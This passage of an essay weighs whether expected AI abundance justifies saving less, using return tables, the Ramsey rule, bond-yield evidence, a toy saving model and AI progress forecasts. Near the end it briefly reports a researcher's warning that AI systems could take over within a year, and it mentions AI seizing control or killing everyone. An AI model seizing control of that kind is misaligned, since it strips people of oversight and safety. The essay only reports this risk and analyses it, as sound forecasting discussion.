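Kelly's example of property is also too broad. Trammell thinks an ordinary house is one of the worst assets to hold in an automated economy. Much of its price reflects the building, which robots could replace cheaply, or its closeness to other people, which may matter less when nobody commutes. The land itself is often worth little, and the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. He writes that the very rich might bid up the price of a beautiful beach, but not of family homes around Kansas City.

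Real estate, mostly their own homes, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, so they shouldn't count on AI to make them rich. Those who own homes could still live in them rent-free in retirement, even if the homes would sell for very little.

### Higher returns also mean less saving

If the advisers are right and AI raises the real return on savings, people would also need to save less to reach a given goal. For example, someone who wants $500,000 in 20 years would need to save about $16,800 a year at a 4% real return, but about $10,900 at 8%, which is more than a third less.

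| Real return | Yearly saving to reach $500,000 in 20 years, starting from nothing | Starting with $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $20,600 | $14,500 |
| 4% | $16,800 | $9,400 |
| 6% | $13,600 | $4,900 |
| 8% | $10,900 | $700 |
| 12% | $6,900 | Nothing |

The effect is largest for people who already have savings. At 8%, someone with $100,000 has nearly finished saving, because that money alone would grow to about $466,000. High returns are a good reason to have invested already, but they don't show that such a person should keep saving.

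If returns stayed high after retirement, the savings target would fall too. A retiree living on the return alone needs $500,000 for an income of $20,000 a year at 4%, but $250,000 at 8%. Saving $250,000 would take about $5,500 a year, a third of the original $16,800. This also answers part of Schrager's worry about longer lives, since someone who spends only the return never runs out of money.

But retirement might cost more. If carers and well-placed flats become expensive, $500,000 will buy less. Saving $16,800 a year at 8% would produce about $769,000, so costs would have to rise by more than half before someone had to save more than they would have at 4%. That could happen to a person who needs years of human care, but it seems less likely for someone healthy whose other bills are falling.

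A higher return does make each dollar saved worth more later. Over 20 years, a dollar grows to $2.19 at 4% and to $4.66 at 8%. Some people will respond by saving more for a richer old age. Others will save less and still reach the retirement they had planned, and Bergman's argument doesn't show that they are making a mistake.

### Whether ordinary savers would get those returns

Owners as a group could receive more income while each dollar invested earned less. In the example from *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, AI's share of total income rises by about 4%, but each unit of AI earns 4.7% less because there are more units. Competition could have the same effect. If many companies sell robot labour, they will cut prices to win customers, and the benefit will go to customers rather than shareholders. The falling prices Musk predicts could therefore reduce the rewards Bergman expects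 for owners.

Profits may also go to companies whose shares ordinary savers can't buy. Trammell writes that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and he expects the fastest growth to come from young private firms. An index fund gives savers some indirect exposure, since listed companies such as Microsoft own stakes in private ones such as OpenAI. It also means they don't have to guess which listed company will win. But 42% of Americans owned no shares at all in 2022, directly or through a fund, so they would miss out on a boom in profits.

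Shares in companies that profit from AI can still be a bad investment if the price is too high. Suppose a share earns $5 a year and sells for $100, and excitement about AI pushes the price to $200. If earnings double to $10, someone who bought at $200 earns 5% a year, the same as buyers earned before. If earnings rise only to $7, they earn 3.5%, even though AI has raised profits by 40%. In the column that Advisor Perspectives carried, Schrager also describes a worse case, in which the data centres don't pay off and the market falls and takes years to recover.

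Share prices could fall even if AI succeeds completely. When new investments offer high returns, people pay less for old ones. An asset that pays $5 a year forever is worth $100 when investors want a 5% return, but only $62.50 when they can get 8% elsewhere. Trammell expects the dividends from an index fund to rise even if its price drops. That would be fine for someone living on the dividends or a 35-year-old who is still buying, but a 64-year-old who has to sell shares next year could lose a lot.

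All of this assumes that people can keep what they own. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a future in which people and AI systems both build up capital, but only as long as the AI respects human property rights. Higher taxes are a more familiar risk. A tax that took half of an 8% return would leave savers with the 4% they started with. However, the steeply progressive capital tax Trammell favours would fall mainly on large fortunes.

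If the government used such a tax to pay everyone a generous income, savers would lose some of their returns but would also need them less. If it didn't, savers would keep more of their returns, and people without savings would have little to live on. Shares could therefore pay best in the future where a retired person most needs the money, which makes them useful insurance against AI enriching only its owners, even for someone who doesn't expect high returns.

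## Whether AI progress justifies saving less

In the Gulf News column of 29 November 2026, Varghese wrote that saving less could make sense if the cost of a home, or of the care a person expects to need, "comes down and stays down", or if a dependable new income comes along. He thinks people should keep saving what they can until they can put a figure on one of these changes.

In Varghese's example, AI cuts a household's monthly bills by 100 dirhams (about $27), but fewer shifts cut its take-home pay by 400 dirhams. Prices have fallen, as Musk predicted, but the household has 300 dirhams less a month. Whether pay falls depends partly on employers. Varghese cites a study of 5,000 customer support agents who resolved about 15% more issues an hour with an AI assistant. A manager could use that gain to answer more calls, raise pay, or avoid replacing people who leave. Varghese also asks which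 country would pay a universal high income to people who work in the United Arab Emirates and plan to retire abroad.

His test is probably too strict. Nobody will know what rent costs in 2055 until close to 2055, and by then a person who is 35 now will have given up most of what they could have bought with their savings. A decent chance of cheap housing and care is some reason to save a little less. How much less depends on how likely those lower prices are and on what the person would live on without them.

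### Why people who expect to be richer save less

A dollar does more for people when they are short of money, so they gain by moving money from years when they have plenty to years when they have little. Workers do this by saving for retirement, and medical students do it by borrowing against their future salaries. People who come to expect more income in old age therefore have a reason to save less today. This is a standard result in the economics of lifetime saving, and it gives Musk's advice a respectable basis.

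Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, applied the result to a whole economy. If everyone expects to be much richer, everyone wants to save less and borrow more, so borrowers have to offer higher interest to find anyone willing to lend. The simplest version is a formula known as the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, g is the yearly growth in consumption, ρ measures impatience, and σ measures how willing people are to let their spending vary from year to year. Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and σ at 1. Growth of 1% a year then gives an ordinary real rate of 2%. Growth of 30% a year, their threshold for AI that transforms the economy for the better, gives 31%.

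Fear of extinction also pushes up real interest rates, because people who doubt they will live to be repaid have little reason to lend. In the paper's data on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth.

One exception to this result is uncertainty. Suppose someone who expected $40,000 a year in retirement learns that AI will make it either $120,000 or $10,000, with equal chances. Their average expected income has risen to $65,000. But if doubling someone's income halves the value of an extra dollar to them, that dollar is worth four times as much at $10,000 as at $40,000, and a third as much at $120,000. On average, an extra dollar of savings has become more than twice as valuable, so they should save more.

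The other exceptions concern what people want. If someone cares only about having more than their neighbours, growth that lifts everybody equally gives them no reason to save less. New goods could have the same effect by giving rich people something worthwhile to spend extra money on. A related criticism of the paper, in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that "economic growth" is not really one thing. A pensioner whose entertainment becomes free but whose nursing care doesn't may look much richer in the statistics yet still need their savings.

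### Interest rates in late 2026

In an earlier online version of the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or investors were badly underestimating it.

It has since become harder to call real rates low. On 2 December 2026, investors could lend to the US government for ten years at 2.91% above inflation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Such a loan comes due in 2036, when Musk says money won't matter. Under the paper's assumptions, a real rate of 2.91% corresponds to growth of about 1.9% a year, which is much too slow to bring abundance.

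But an average doesn't show whether investors see a modest chance of something dramatic. Suppose they expected 1% growth for ten years, except for a one-in-five chance that growth would jump to 30% in the last two years. Under the same assumptions, the ten-year rate would be about 2.8%, close to the actual one. With an 80% chance of the jump, it would be near 6%. So the actual rate is consistent with investors seeing some chance of a boom shortly before 2036, but it would be hard to reconcile with the confidence Musk has expressed.

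Interest rates may not imply even a modest chance of AI abundance, because other things also raise them. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) showed that most of the rise in ten-year rates since late February was in real rates, so it wasn't mainly compensation for expected inflation. *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) reported that Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank thought rising long-term yields might reflect hopes of an AI productivity boom. However, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) linked the highest real borrowing costs in more than a decade to heavy bond sales by AI companies and governments. Borrowing to build data centres raises rates even if nobody expects abundance.

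The economist Robin Brooks blames government deficits for the rise in long-term yields, but two falls in AI shares offer only weak evidence on whether he is right. He reasoned that if AI had pushed yields up, they should drop when investors soured on it. Brooks (2026) reported in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* that yields barely moved when AI shares fell in early November. During an earlier scare, on 15 October, the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points despite two bad inflation reports, according to Yardeni (2026) in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*. That seems to support the AI explanation, but MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) describes October's buyers as people moving out of falling shares into something safe.

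Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, ran a more systematic test, using US government bond yields around 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 when leading AI companies released major models. Yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and stayed down for at least 15 trading days. In their model, this means the releases led investors to expect slower growth, a lower chance of some extreme outcome, or both. That is surprising if better AI should bring abundance closer. The last release they studied was in December 2024, so the evidence is old for such a fast-moving field.

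Their theory bears on Musk's claim that money won't matter "either way". They call the two extreme outcomes "bliss", where scarcity ends, and "doom", where humanity goes extinct. Savings are useless in both, so expecting either one has the same effect on bond prices, and nobody can tell from those prices which one investors expect.

High interest rates wouldn't necessarily mean that people should save less, either. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) considers a future in which people's existing wealth determines how much AI labour they control, so households compete to build up wealth beforehand. One-year interest rates in the model rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition, because lenders want more for giving up money they could use to secure a larger share of AI labour. Chow and colleagues would see high rates as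 a sign that people had less reason to save, but in this model rates are high because households are trying to get richer before control of AI labour is divided up.

Today's interest rates make saving less attractive to someone who believes Musk's forecast over the one implied by bond prices. They expect to be rich later, so by the Ramsey rule they should want a return far above the 2.91% they can get. The same low rate gives everyone else a reason to doubt Musk's forecast.

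### A two-period example

A small model makes it possible to see how much the chance of abundance should matter. A person earns 1 during their working life, saves s of it, and spends the rest. Their savings double by retirement, when they also receive an income floor of b, which for most Americans would be Social Security. With probability p, shared abundance arrives by then and makes the savings worthless. The person chooses s to maximise

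ln(1 − s) + (1 − p) · ln(b + 2s)

The first term is the satisfaction from spending while working. The second is the satisfaction from spending in retirement, multiplied by the chance that they still have to pay for it. There is no term for life under abundance, because it is equally good however much they saved. The logarithms make an extra dollar worth less the more a person already spends, which builds in the advisers' point that poverty in old age is a worse mistake than frugality at 40.

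At the best choice, the person loses as much from saving one more dollar as they can expect to gain from it:

1/(1 − s) = 2(1 − p)/(b + 2s)

Solving for s gives

s = (2(1 − p) − b) / (2(2 − p))

or zero if that is negative.

| Chance of shared abundance, p | Share of pay saved if b = 0.4 | Share of pay saved if b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.475 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
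| 0.8 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.045 |

These figures illustrate how the model's parts interact and are not advice. The saving rates are far too high for real life, partly because the model assumes that work and retirement last equally long. The differences between the rows are more useful than the rates themselves.

The average Social Security benefit is roughly 40% of the earnings of someone making $60,000, which corresponds to a floor of 0.4. If that person put the chance of shared abundance at 80%, the figure Musk gave in 2024 for his benign scenario, they would save nothing. So Musk's advice isn't absurd on his own assumptions, even after allowing for how much a poor pensioner needs each dollar.

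It depends heavily on the floor, though, so Musk's advice relies on a public pension that he expects to become unnecessary. With b at 0.1, the person still saves an eighth of their pay at the same 80%. A foreign worker in Dubai with little pension entitlement anywhere might be in this position. If the projected 22% cut to Social Security lowered the American's floor from 0.4 to about 0.31, they would go back to saving nearly 4% of their pay.

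People who fear poverty more than logarithmic utility implies would save more at high values of p. If the value of an extra dollar were inversely proportional to the square of spending, the person with a floor of 0.4 would save about 9% at p = 0.8. Reasonable people can differ in how much they fear poverty, for reasons unrelated to AI.

The model's most serious omission is job loss before retirement. The person in it is certain to earn a wage of 1 until they retire, so they never need savings to replace lost wages before then. Adding the risk of job loss would raise the amount they should save, perhaps by a lot.

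### How fast AI is improving

The strongest recent evidence that AI could advance very quickly came from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, reviewing internal data and interviewing roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

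If AI speeds up AI research, the next improvement may take less time than the last. The finding therefore matters more than a doubling in, say, the number of researchers, which wouldn't compound in the same way.

The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Many of the tasks have clear right answers, unlike much paid work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the central judgement.

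Five days later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

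METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues now infer a speed-up from it that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance less than three months earlier. A surprise that large is a good reason to change one's mind, but it also shows that their model was wrong about something, and they haven't reached a firm conclusion about what.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, though Mowshowitz also acknowledges many sceptics. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, warned that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

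In October, by contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and said that people remained involved even where AI had automated parts of the work. The two companies may be at different stages, or METR may have measured something that Google didn't. On 29 November, an interview with Google DeepMind's new chief, carried by the Financial Times, ran in Arabic under a headline about the company's models developing themselves. The headline is compatible with the October finding, since AI can help with research without yet making the whole process much faster.

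Bond investors may not have reacted to any of this. The ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% on 6 November, the day after METR's report, to 2.92% on 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). The timing suggests a link to the report, but MarketWatch attributed the month's rise in yields to fears that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates to slow inflation.

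### Why a forecast of AI is not a value of p

The AI Futures Project's 35% to 65% should not be used as p in the formula, because it is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, and p is the chance that a particular person's savings will be worthless by the time they need them. Using the forecast as p would wrongly imply that a person should cut their saving roughly in half.

Lifland and colleagues describe the AI in their second forecast as able to automate all white-collar work. Abundance also depends on robots, as Musk accepts, and on a programme that gives people without savings a lasting share of it.

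Suppose someone who will retire in 2050 thinks there is a 90% chance of superintelligence by then. If it comes, they see a 60% chance that it makes housing and care very cheap in time, and if that happens too, a 60% chance that people without savings get a dependable share. Multiplying these probabilities gives a p of about 0.32. With a floor of 0.4, they would save 28% of their pay under the model, compared with 40% if abundance were impossible.

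By the same calculation, news about AI alone should change saving only a little. If the person had thought superintelligence only 50% likely before reading METR's report, their p would have been 0.18 and they would have saved 0.34. Going from 50% to 90% is a huge change of mind, but it cuts their saving by only about a sixth. The same proportional cut would take someone who puts 15% of their pay into a pension down to about 12.5%. Even if the person were certain of superintelligence, the model's answer would be 0.27, because the doubts about robots and politics would remain.

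(The 60% figures are invented. A person who thinks superintelligence would quickly solve the problems of robots and housing should use a higher number for the second step, and someone who has watched Congress put off fixing Social Security may want a lower one for the third.)

Soares's reason for not saving is extinction, which doesn't depend on those later steps. People who share Christiano's fears therefore need fewer steps to get from a forecast of AI to a reason for saving less, though they still have to judge how likely AI is to kill everyone rather than only take control. Lifland and colleagues want governments and companies to pause or greatly slow the most advanced AI development. A pause or slowdown would lower the risk of disaster and probably delay abundance, and both effects would make savings more likely to be useful.

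Faster AI progress also increases the risk of losing one's job, which the model leaves out. An office worker who takes the 2027 forecasts seriously should expect a better chance of abundance by 2050 but a worse chance of still having their job in 2030. Abundance would reduce the need for savings, but the risk to their job is a reason to save more, at least for the next few years. Which consideration matters more depends on the person. A nurse with a secure post and a public pension might reasonably save a little less, while a junior programmer who believes the same forecasts should probably build up cash.
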